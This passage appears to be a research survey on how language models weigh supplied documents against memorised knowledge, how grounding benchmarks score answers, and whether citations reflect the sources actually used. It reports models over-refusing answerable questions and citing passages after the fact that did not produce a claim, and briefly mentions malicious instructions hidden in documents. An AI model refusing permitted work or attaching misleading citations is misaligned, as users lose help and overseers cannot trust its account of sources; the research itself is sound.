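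Heads also specialise by subject. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found one head that strongly supported the context answer for some kinds of question and the remembered answer for others. Its average effect was close to zero, so a search over the whole dataset would have missed it. Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the original analysis on Llama 3.1 8B and found much less specialisation. One head contributed heavily to the context answer, while many heads together supported the remembered one.

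An attention head's effect can reverse when the passage changes, even if the subject stays the same. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested Gemma-2b on world capitals, first with a single false sentence and then with a coherent paragraph arguing for the false capital. With the sentence, removing any one of four heads raised the probability of the false capital by 0.11 to 0.18. With the paragraph, removing one of those heads lowered it by 0.17, and removing another lowered it by 0.13.

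The additive picture helps to explain why. A head's contribution depends on the state it receives, which depends on the passage and on everything earlier layers have added. For the same reason, the effects of separate interventions don't simply add up. Li and colleagues tried to make the model give the true capital despite the misleading paragraph. Intervening on the best single component raised the true capital's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and intervening on the best three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

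### A direction for trusting the context

If attention heads change roles from prompt to prompt, the balance between context and prior knowledge may be easier to find in the residual stream, the vector that all the heads write to. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports that a single direction in this vector can control which of the two a model follows. The instructions to follow the context or prior knowledge corresponded to distinct values along that direction in models that were good at switching on instruction, but not in models that were bad at it.

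Being able to turn such a knob from outside doesn't prove that the model uses it. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested for this difference by keeping a false claim fixed and varying its authority. They wrote either that the grass "is definitely purple" or that there was "an unverified rumor" that it was. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim in 90% of the confident versions and 14% of the rumours.

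Subtracting the model's average internal state under low authority from its average under high authority, using prompts in which context and memory agreed, gave a direction for authority. Adding a large multiple of this vector to the rumour prompts raised the rate at which the model followed the context from 14% to 76%. This technique, called steering, may push the state further than any ordinary prompt would.

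So they also swapped values that had arisen naturally. If *s* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *z* is how far a state lies along it, the edit to a rumour prompt is

h′ = h + (z_high − z_low) · s.

The edit replaces the state's value along the direction with the value from the matching confident prompt and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Shih and colleagues made this edit at eight layers and did the reverse for the confident prompts. They report that the swaps closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B, while random directions closed almost none of it. These percentages add the effects of the two swaps, so a complete reversal of both would score 200%. On average, each swap moved the answers by 15% to 34% of the gap. The direction does influence the choice, but most of the effect of authority must reach the answer in some other way.

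The direction also transferred poorly to other subjects. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours closed 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for one learned from materials. In a test with countries and US states, authority could be read almost perfectly from the model's state across the two subjects, yet changing the state along that direction at any one layer moved the answers by at most 3.8 percentage points. Editing one layer instead of eight may partly explain the small effect, but being able to read authority from the state didn't guarantee that changing it would affect the answers much.

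Gupta and Gupta estimated a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B that still affected context-following after they trained the model further. The training used pairs of preferred and rejected answers and raised context-following on one test from 58.6% to 96.4%. Seven of the eight most important heads were the same before and after. On a second test, subtracting the original direction from the trained model left context-following 27.6 points lower than subtracting a random direction of equal size. The training seems mostly to have strengthened a mechanism the model already had.

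### Entropy neurons

A feed-forward network consists of thousands of neurons, each adding its own vector to the state when active. Entropy neurons strongly affect how evenly the model spreads probability over possible answers, but have little effect on how it ranks them. They write mainly in directions that the final matrix maps to nearly zero, but they can still shrink or stretch all the scores together through the rescaling before that matrix.

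In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons hold back copying. Each prompt contained a false statement followed by the start of the same statement, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model's answer could match the context ("Italy"), its memory ("France") or neither. They fixed each selected entropy neuron in the last layer of five models at its average activation. These neurons made up less than 0.2% of the layer in each model. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of other neurons. The table gives the results, with the average for random neurons in brackets.

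| Model | All answers that changed source | From neither to context | From memory to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. In four of the five models, ablating these neurons led the model to copy from the context in some cases where its answer had matched neither the context nor its memory. But ablation seldom turned a remembered answer into a copied one, and in three models it did so less often than ablating random neurons. The neurons seem to matter more when the model has no firm answer than when its memory and the context conflict.

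The size of the effect also depends heavily on the replacement value. Fixing the neurons in Llama 3 8B at three standard deviations above their average, instead of at the average, changed the source of 99.5% of answers. With a value that extreme, the result probably reflects damage to the model more than what the neurons normally do.

### What large models do with a contradicting document

Earlier behavioural studies seemed to contradict each other. In a 2021 experiment, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time when a document contradicted it. In a 2024 experiment, they adopted the document's answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that researchers had been comparing different situations. The paper distinguishes between a document shown on its own, one shown after the model has committed to an answer, and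 a task that specifies which source to use.

Jeripity Venkata tested five large models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each question came with a sentence that gave a wrong answer. The questions fell into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer for the least-viewed and most-viewed groups. The last column comes from a smaller experiment with 100 of the questions.

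| Model | Document alone | After stating its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 98.7% | 95.3% / 71.7% | 11.8% / 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% / 98.7% | 94.6% / 71.0% | 11.8% / 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% / 97.3% | 96.0% / 94.5% | 11.8% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% / 94.0% | 64.4% / 43.4% | 76.5% / 39.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% / 72.0% | 84.6% / 53.8% | 55.9% / 27.3% |

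When the document stood alone, four of the five models followed it in 94% to 100% of cases, however well known the subject was. Only Llama 4 Maverick followed it noticeably less often for famous subjects. In a version of the test where the prompt merely told GPT-5.5 what it had answered before, it followed the document in 98% of cases, whether that answer had been right or wrong. Lack of knowledge therefore doesn't seem to explain why GPT-5.5 followed the document, although the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without one.

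In the second situation, the model answered first and then read "New source disagrees" and the false sentence. Fame now made a difference in every model, though only barely in Gemini. DeepSeek's figures are low partly because it gave neither answer in about a quarter of cases, and the table counts those as not following the document.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the resistance to memory, which the model's first answer has activated. But that answer is also now part of the conversation, so the model could be copying the right director's name from the context as well as recalling it. The effect of fame suggests that memory plays some part, but this design can't separate recall from copying.

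Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models almost always followed it. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly gave their own answers, even though the false sentence was still in the prompt. Gemini had followed the document in nearly every other condition but did so here for only 3% of the famous subjects, so it evidently could answer from memory but didn't by default.

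### When the context crowds out memory

Even a passage that doesn't contradict what a model knows can keep the model from using that knowledge. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked six models about single facts and kept the facts each model knew. They then asked questions that required combining one of those facts with new information. For example, the prompt might say that someone called Z-man was born on Earth and ask for the shape of the planet he was born on, so the model has to recall that the Earth is round.

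On biology questions, Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" 23.9% of the time with no added information and 62.7% of the time when the prompt contained one of the two facts needed to answer. GPT-4o's rate rose from 36.5% to 59.9%. Llama's rate fell to 0.1% when the prompt contained both facts, so it could combine them when it was given both. OpenAI's o1-preview was the exception, choosing "unknown" less often with one fact than with no added information.

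Cheng and colleagues report the same suppression with irrelevant text, and say that on scientific questions all six models disregarded their own knowledge in more than 60% of cases. Jeripity Venkata extends that figure to every subject and illustrates it with a passage on medieval poetry placed before a question about a film. The original experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, because the figure applies only to scientific knowledge and the irrelevant passages stayed close to the topic. For example, a question about someone's occupation came with other text about occupations, and a model might reasonably treat such a passage as the source of the answer.

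### What shifts the balance

Fouilhé and colleagues returned to the question about capitals with their 31 open models, varying one thing at a time. Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across six kinds of fact, partly because small models have fewer facts to recall. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of a single book in the test, so their answers from the context there are weak evidence that they prefer it to memory.

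How often a country's name occurs in ordinary text mattered in 17 of the 31 models, but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Even rare countries may have appeared often enough in its training data for it to learn them well. Training after pretraining also had inconsistent effects, lowering the share of remembered answers by 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and raising it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral 3.

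Wording mattered more than any of these. After the false statement, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt continued as a question and answer, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. The facts and the conflict were the same in both cases, so a test with only one wording would have made the model look either wholly dependent on its context or nearly immune to it.

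Unrelated text between the statement and the question also had large effects. In Pythia-2.8B, about 100 words on plant cells raised the share of answers that came from the context from 29% to 93%, but in other model families the same text lowered it by up to 38.8 points. A coherent passage supporting the false claim had a more predictable effect, raising context-following in all 31 models. This fits Jeripity Venkata's explanation of the conflicting early results, which wasn't tested directly, that models follow fluent documents more often than documents with one name swapped.

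Two further checks on the Pythia models show how crude copying can be. When the prompt stated the false capital twice instead of once, models of every size gave that answer between 85% and 97% of the time. When the prompt said that the capital was *not* London, the largest model chose London 42 percentage points less often, but the smallest chose it about as often as before because it was copying the city's name largely regardless of the rest of the sentence.

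### From small models to large ones

Nearly all the internal evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) mainly analyses Llama 3.1 8B, but it also found that the same types of conflict became detectable in the same order in the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model from OpenAI. It concludes that these mechanisms are inherent to modern language models, but two models are limited evidence for such a general claim. As the experiments on authority showed, a state can also be readable without having much effect on the answer.

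The general structure probably carries over to large language models, because they also add the outputs of heads and feed-forward layers to a running state, where copied and remembered information must meet. The two answers separated late in every model family that Fouilhé and colleagues examined. Lists of particular memory heads are less likely to carry over, since even within a single small model they failed to transfer from capitals to companies, or from one sentence to a paragraph.

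Trends from small models can also be misleading about large ones. Four of the five large models that Jeripity Venkata tested followed a false document almost every time, though the largest models should resist it most if larger models rely more on memory. But the two studies also differ in their questions and prompts. Fouilhé and colleagues asked mostly about capitals, which nearly every model knows, and gave all models plain text to continue, while Jeripity Venkata asked chat models about films and books. Since wording alone can change the results so much, these differences may well outweigh the effect of size.

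An internal direction that controls how much a model relies on the context fits the behaviour of large models better than a fixed set of memory heads. It would explain how one instruction can switch Gemini from almost always deferring to the context to almost always resisting it, while its knowledge stays the same. None of these studies has looked for such a direction in Gemini, Claude or GPT-5.5, whose weights are not public. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick have public weights, and they responded least to the instruction to use their own knowledge. Comparing their internal states under the two instructions would show whether activity along the direction barely changes, or changes without affecting the answer.

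Large models also write at length before they answer, but most of the internal experiments measure only the next word or the next few. In one instruction, Cheng and colleagues told models to state their knowledge about a question before answering it. Once a model has written "the capital of Poland is Warsaw", that sentence is part of its context, and the copying heads can copy "Warsaw" as easily as "London".

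## Checking answers against supplied documents

Checking whether documents support an answer requires only the answer and the documents, so researchers can test commercial models whose weights are secret. Finding out what caused the answer is harder, because it usually takes repeated runs or access to the network's internal states. Most published scores for grounding measure support.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

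One sentence can contain both a correct detail and an invented one, so a checker usually begins by splitting the answer into single claims. It then compares each claim with the documents and calculates

support = supported claims / all claims.

Suppose a model receives this news item: "The Eiffel Tower closed on Tuesday because of a strike. The operator expects to reopen it on Thursday. Visitors with tickets for the closed days will get a refund." A user asks what is going on, and the model makes four claims in its reply: "A strike closed the 330-metre Eiffel Tower on Tuesday. It should reopen on Wednesday, and people with tickets for the closed days will get their money back."

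| Claim | News item | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A strike closed the tower on Tuesday | Says so | Supported |
| The tower is 330 metres tall | Gives no height | Unsupported |
| The tower should reopen on Wednesday | Says Thursday | Unsupported |
| People with tickets for the closed days will get a refund | Says so | Supported |

The score is 2/4, or 0.5. The height is correct, but it fails the test that Rashkin and colleagues proposed, because nobody could truthfully say "According to this news item, the tower is 330 metres tall." The model must have taken the figure from its training, which matters even when the figure is right. A new antenna raised the tower from 324 to 330 metres in 2022, so a model trained mostly on older text might have written 324, and a reader with only the news item couldn't have caught the error.

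Many tests replace this ratio with the share of answers in which every claim is supported, which is a much stricter measure for long answers. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims is fully supported only 67% of the time. A model that scores 70% on such a test may therefore make very few unsupported claims.

### Classifiers and judging models

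A document entails a claim if the claim has to be true whenever the document is. An entailment classifier is a network trained on labelled pairs of texts to estimate whether one entails the other. It outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the tester picks a threshold above which a claim counts as supported. These classifiers can be small and take little compute to run. For example, HHEM-2.1-Open, from the software company Vectara, has 110 million parameters.

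The alternative is to use a general language model as a judge. The judge gets the document, the answer and written instructions, and returns a verdict. Judges can follow more complicated instructions than classifiers, but cost more to run.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of checker in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, using four collections of summaries that people had already labelled. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries a checker passes and the share of unfaithful ones it catches, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o had the best average, 77.4%, when judging whole summaries. HHEM-2.1-Open averaged 65.8% on whole summaries and 67.1% when another model first split them into claims.

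Splitting summaries into claims didn't help every checker. GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when it judged lists of claims, although the prompt was also different. One possible reason is that a claim loses its context when taken out of a summary. For example, "it reopened a day later" no longer makes clear what reopened or what happened the day before.

Most of the checkers did worse on FaithBench, which contains 750 summaries by ten models. The best balanced accuracy was 68.8%. FaithBench uses articles on which automatic checkers had disagreed, so checkers fail more often on it than on ordinary text.

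### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding to test long answers to requests about long documents. It has 1,719 examples, according to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as finance, medicine and law. Each example includes a document, an instruction to use only that document, and a request for something like a summary or an explanation. The writers avoided requests that need mathematics or expert knowledge.

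*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept these examples but replaced the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 now each decide whether every claim in an answer is grounded or needs no grounding, and the score averages their verdicts. Using judges from two companies is meant to limit models' tendency to favour their own output.

In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9% and GPT-5 with 69.6%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%, and OpenAI's o4-mini came last of 15 models with 29.3%. Doroshenko reported in a newsletter on AI benchmarks that GPT-5.2 had taken the lead by 25 March 2026 with 76.17%.

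These scores depend a lot on the judges. LLM Stats lists a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, apparently under the original judges, which is 13.6 points above the model's score under the new ones. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues tested judges on 320 answers that people had rated. Their published rates imply that people accepted 252 and rejected 68. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the original judges, passed 58 of those 68.

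The new judges are stricter but still make many mistakes:

| Judge | Good answers passed (of 252) | Bad answers passed (of 68) | Verdicts matching people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 35 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 22 | 71.6% |

Most of the answers were good, so a judge that passed every answer would have matched people's verdicts 79% of the time without catching any bad ones. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues therefore chose judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on good and bad answers. Both new judges had a macro-F1 of about 65 out of 100.

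These errors also limit what a model can score. If the judges made mistakes at the same rates on every model's answers, a model that was always grounded would score about 78%, and one that was never grounded would still score about 42%. GPT-5.2's 76.17% would then be close to the maximum, and a true difference of ten points between two models would appear as less than four. The error rates can't be quite that constant, though, because o4-mini scored well below 42%. The judges must either have been harsher on its answers or have disqualified many of them for not addressing the request.

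### Vectara's leaderboard and FaithJudge

Vectara's leaderboard uses a classifier called HHEM to test summaries. Each model is asked to summarise a set of articles using only what they contain, and HHEM estimates the share of summaries with any unsupported content. Vectara calls this share the hallucination rate.

On the original leaderboard, half the articles were shorter than about 217 words, and the best models eventually made almost no errors that HHEM could detect. Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard* records the standings on 12 August 2025, when the leading models had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.1%. Vectara then replaced the articles with a larger and harder set. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* lists over 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words in the new set and dates the latest update to 11 May 2026.

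Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a secondary source, reports that as of March 2026, hallucination rates on the new articles were 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are about ten times the leading rates on the old leaderboard, but the new articles are longer and Vectara also changed the version of HHEM, so the increase doesn't show that models got worse. Vectara keeps the new articles private so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts.

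Tamber and colleagues, several of them from Vectara, proposed FaithJudge to reduce the checker's errors. FaithJudge gives the judging model the summary to assess, along with other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the unsupported passages. These examples show which mistakes summaries of that article tend to contain and what people counted as unsupported. With nine such examples, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench, compared with at most 68.8% without them.

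FaithJudge's ranking of ten models was also closer to the human annotators' ranking than Vectara's original leaderboard was. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the opposite order from the annotators, while the leaderboard reversed 16.

Details that are true but missing from the article remained difficult to judge. FaithBench labels these "Benign" and uses "Unwanted" for errors that contradict the article or have no support anywhere. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries labelled Unwanted but passed 50 of the 84 labelled Benign. A summary that added the correct height of the Eiffel Tower would probably pass, even if the article didn't mention it. People also disagree about these cases, so some of the measured error may come from the labels.

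The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates for 12 models, from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4.1 at 11.94% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 16.05%. FaithJudge's main limitation is that people must first annotate several answers based on the same source. This is practical for a fixed set of test articles, but not for a company that wants to check answers about a new contract.

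### Support from the wrong passage

FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboard supply text that the model is supposed to use. A search usually returns a mixture of suitable and unsuitable passages, and an unsuitable passage can fully support an answer. An example is a 2019 company profile when the question is who runs the company today.

*GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the passages given to a model support its answers. It has 2,366 questions and over 35,000 passages, most from the web and the rest from collections such as company emails and financial filings. Professional annotators marked each passage as answering the question, related to it, outdated, of unknown value or irrelevant, then wrote a reference answer to each question from the relevant passages. GPT-4o judged the models' answers sentence by sentence, and an answer passed only if every sentence had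 support or needed none.

The share of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers that passed fell from 68.5% when any supplied passage could count as support to 51.8% when only relevant passages counted. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, it fell from 81.1% to 67.8%. The models were often summarising whatever the search had returned, including irrelevant passages.

The main score also requires an answer to address the question adequately. Amazon's Nova Pro scored highest, at 60.7%. It scored 75.3% where more than two-thirds of the passages were relevant, and 43.9% where fewer than a third were. Sorodoc and colleagues warn that a single judge from the GPT family may favour GPT models, and suggest combining several judges or using human ratings. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores poorly predict how newer models would perform.

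### When the documents don't hold the answer

When the search finds nothing that answers the question, the model should decline to answer. The support ratio can't measure this, because "The documents don't say" makes no claim about the subject and so adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator. Researchers instead use a separate set of questions whose answers are missing from the documents and count how often the model declines. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper to do this, under the name "negative rejection".

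In GaRAGe, models usually tried to answer even when the supplied passages were insufficient, as they were for 427 questions. GPT-4o declined to answer 31.1% of these questions, more than any other model, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 25.3% and Mistral 5.2%. When the passages were sufficient, no model declined more than 3.3% of questions.

Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) found in *LIT-RAGBench* that models from 2024 and 2025 declined to answer much more often. Their test has 114 questions in Japanese, with an English translation. For 54 questions, the model receives at least eight documents in random order, including the ones it needs. These questions require skills such as combining documents, calculating, or reading tables. Another 54 repeat the same questions with the needed documents removed. In the last six, the needed documents contradict each other or break off partway. The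 model is instructed to say when it can't answer from the documents, and GPT-4.1 compares each response with a reference answer.

The table gives results for the English version. The first column covers the 60 questions where a model should decline to answer or, if the documents conflict, point out the conflict. The second covers the 54 questions it should answer.

| Model | Handled missing or faulty evidence correctly | Declined although the answer was there |
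|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.7% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 93.3% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 9.3% |
| o3 | 83.3% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 81.7% | 1.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score in the first column but also refused 20 of the 54 questions it could have answered. In Japanese it refused only eight, so its refusals depended partly on the language. A model that refused everything would score almost perfectly in the first column and 100% in the second, so a high refusal rate is hard to interpret without the second column.

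The contrast with GaRAGe may be due to most of the models in LIT-RAGBench being newer. It may also be due to LIT-RAGBench's use of fictional companies and products, which leaves a model little to recall when documents are missing. GaRAGe asks about real subjects, so its models could fill gaps from memory. Neither test covers a search that returns nothing, which can happen with tools.

No model reached 90% overall on LIT-RAGBench. Itai and colleagues rank GPT-5 first in both Japanese and English, with 87.2%, but the category scores they publish for it average 86.2% in Japanese and 84.9% in English. In Japanese, o4-mini has a higher average, 87.7%. The benchmark has too few questions to rank the top models reliably.

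Some of the lost points were also unrelated to grounding. When a question asked for a capacity in gigabytes, the judge marked "500 MB" wrong and required "0.5 GB", although the document supported both.

### Short answers and remembered answers

Support scores favour cautious answers. A model that makes one safe claim scores 1.0, while a model that makes ten useful claims and gets one wrong scores 0.9, or zero if every claim has to pass. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The financial report fully supports the reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", but the reply doesn't explain why revenue fell.

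FACTS Grounding deals with this by having the judges decide separately whether an answer addresses the request. If it doesn't, it counts as wrong however well supported it is. GaRAGe uses a similar check, comparing each response with a human-written answer. This check lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 81.1% to 70.5%, but GPT-4o's only from 62.9% to 59.3%, so some of Gemini's lead had come from answers that were well supported but inadequate.

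Vectara's leaderboard has no comparable check on quality. It counts responses of five words or fewer as refusals, but a model could get a perfect score by copying the article. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge this and treat usefulness separately. FaithJudge, however, counts a response as hallucinated if it fails to summarise the article meaningfully.

Support scores also can't show whether a model took its answer from the document. A model that wrote "330-metre" from memory would get full credit if the news item happened to mention the height. The original Vectara articles came from sources such as Wikipedia and CNN, which models may well have seen in training. Documents that contradict a model's memory reveal when it has answered from memory, but none of these scores requires such documents.

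LIT-RAGBench comes closest to solving this problem. It asks about salaries at a fictional company, which a model can't have learned beforehand, so a correct figure almost certainly came from the documents. The paired questions are a stronger test, because a model that answers with the needed documents and declines without them has changed its response with the input. Itai and colleagues report the two sets of questions separately, so their results don't show how often a model did both.

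## Whether a cited source produced the claim

Suppose a model answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin [1]", and passage 1 reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The citation is correct because the passage supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues, who give this example, call a citation faithful only if the cited passage also had a causal effect on the claim. If the model wrote "Berlin" from memory and then cited passage 1 because it matched, the citation would be correct but not faithful.

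This can happen because the citation usually comes after the claim. When the model chooses a citation, the claim is already in its context, so it can easily pick a passage that resembles the claim, wherever the claim came from. The resemblance can be superficial. Wallat and colleagues imagine a second passage, "Berlin has the best night-life", which a model might cite just because it contains the right word. In some systems, the model writes the whole answer without citations, and a later search finds passages to attach. Those citations may all be correct, but they can't show what the model used to write the answer.

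### Deleting sources

Researchers find out what produced a claim by changing the context and measuring the effect on the answer. The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one passage and recalculates the probability of the original answer. If deleting a passage lowers the probability of "Berlin" from 0.9 to 0.3, the passage mattered. The method takes one run per passage and never deletes two passages together.

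Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many sources at once:

1. The software splits the context into sources, usually sentences, and keeps or deletes each one at random with equal probability.
2. The model calculates the probability *p* of its original answer from what is left, and the software converts it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
3. After a few dozen such runs, the software fits a linear model,

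log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

where vᵢ is 1 if source *i* was present and 0 if it was not. The weight wᵢ is that source's credit for the answer. The fitting method penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, because an answer usually rests on only a few sentences. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

In tests on two small open models, deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest generally lowered the answer's probability at least as much as deleting those chosen by other methods, such as measuring attention. ContextCite also ranked malicious instructions hidden in a document as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a later method that compares the model's output probabilities directly, without fitting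 a separate model.

If a model would have made a claim without a source, a test of causes should give that source almost no credit, even if the source supports the claim. But the test can also miss a source that the model did use. Suppose a model draws on a document to write "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age comes from the document by way of the first sentence. When the software deletes the document, it leaves the first sentence in place, so the age may appear to have no source.

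### Two passages that say the same thing

Deletion also has trouble when the context repeats itself. Suppose passages A and B both state the answer, and the model gives it these probabilities:

| Passages in the context | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.2 |

Leave-one-out gives passages A and B each a credit of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, although together they raise the probability by 0.7.

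Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by adding the passages one at a time in every possible order. As *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes, a document's value is its marginal contribution averaged over all the orders. If A comes first, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, and if it comes second, it adds nothing:

credit for A = ½ × (0.9 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.9) = 0.35

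B also gets 0.35, and the two credits add up to the full 0.7. The drawback is that even ten passages have 1,024 possible subsets, so in practice researchers have to estimate the values from a sample.

A linear fit like ContextCite's also splits the credit equally, but it predicts the effects of deletion badly. If it is fitted to the four cases above without the penalty, it predicts a probability of about 0.96 with both passages and 0.79 with one, although deleting one passage does not change the actual probability. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn of this failure and suggest testing the fit on a few extra deletions.

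Real documents often repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe an election report in which the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than before, 92%, appears in both a chart and a sentence on page 7 and again in both forms on page 34. They covered such passages with grey boxes and tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. When the context contained another copy of the fact, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct with the listed source covered but failed once every known copy was covered. Leave-one-out would have classed the listed source as unnecessary in all those cases.

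Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on one of the models. The listed source received about a third as much credit as an unrepeated source, while all the copies together received about as much as an unrepeated source. This is roughly the split in the example. But when two passages receive equal credit, the model may still have taken its whole answer from one of them, and no pattern of deletions can show which.

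### Changing a source instead

Removing a cited passage leaves the model's own memory of the same fact in place. If the model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, removing a passage that says so changes its answer little, even if the model would have followed a passage that named another city.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages it was given. They replaced it everywhere in the passages with a false one and asked again. A model that repeats the original value is answering from memory. The smallest of the six open models, with 0.5 billion parameters, did this for 1.2% of usable claims, and Llama 3.1 8B did it for 15.7%. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the remembered claims still carried a citation.

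The results for Qwen2.5-7B show how deletion and substitution can lead to different conclusions. The model could produce 220 of the values without any passages, so deleting the passages would tend to show little effect on those answers. But the model followed the edited passage for 191 of the 220, so those answers depended on the passage even though the model could produce the original values without it.

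A model answers from memory more often when the change to the source is less believable. Qwen2.5-7B kept its original date in 4.6% of cases when the new date was 2 to 5 years away, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. In about a quarter of its records, the larger Qwen2.5-14B instead gave both the passage's value and the one from memory, and flagged the source as seemingly wrong.

Abbas and colleagues then looked for a way to identify the remembered claims without editing anything. They scored each method by how often it ranked a remembered claim above one taken from the passages, so guessing would score 0.5. Leave-one-out averaged 0.61, and ContextCite, which they ran on one model, scored 0.51. The best methods scored about 0.79 and compared the model's probabilities at the disputed value with and without the passages. Even these mostly detected whether the model could supply a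 fact without the passages, and a model that can do so may still have taken the fact from them.

An entailment classifier, which checks whether a source supports a claim, also averaged only 0.51. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models answering from memory and picking citations that agree with the answer. That gives good reason to expect support checks to fail in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result, because the edited passages no longer contained the remembered value. A competent checker should have rejected nearly all the remembered claims, but this classifier seems to have missed changed dates.

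### Moving a citation with four words

Wallat and colleagues' figure of up to 57% unfaithful citations comes from another kind of test. They took a short phrase from an answer by Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, added it to a passage that the answer hadn't cited for that phrase, and asked the model the same question again. A model that cites the passages it used should not start citing the altered one. Among answers that repeated the phrase, Command R+ cited the altered passage 57% of the time if the original search had returned it as relevant, and 12% of the time if it was a random document.

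*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) repeated the test with smaller models and a control. Each model received a question with five passages and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. Software then copied four consecutive words from a cited sentence in the answer to the end of a passage that the model hadn't cited for that sentence. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the software added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still there.

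The control is the same context without the planted words. Subtracting its result gives the effect of the planting:

effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version, the control rate is zero by definition, because removing the planted words restores the original context, where the model hadn't cited the passage for that claim. A second version plants the words in a passage from another question. Without those words, models cited the passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

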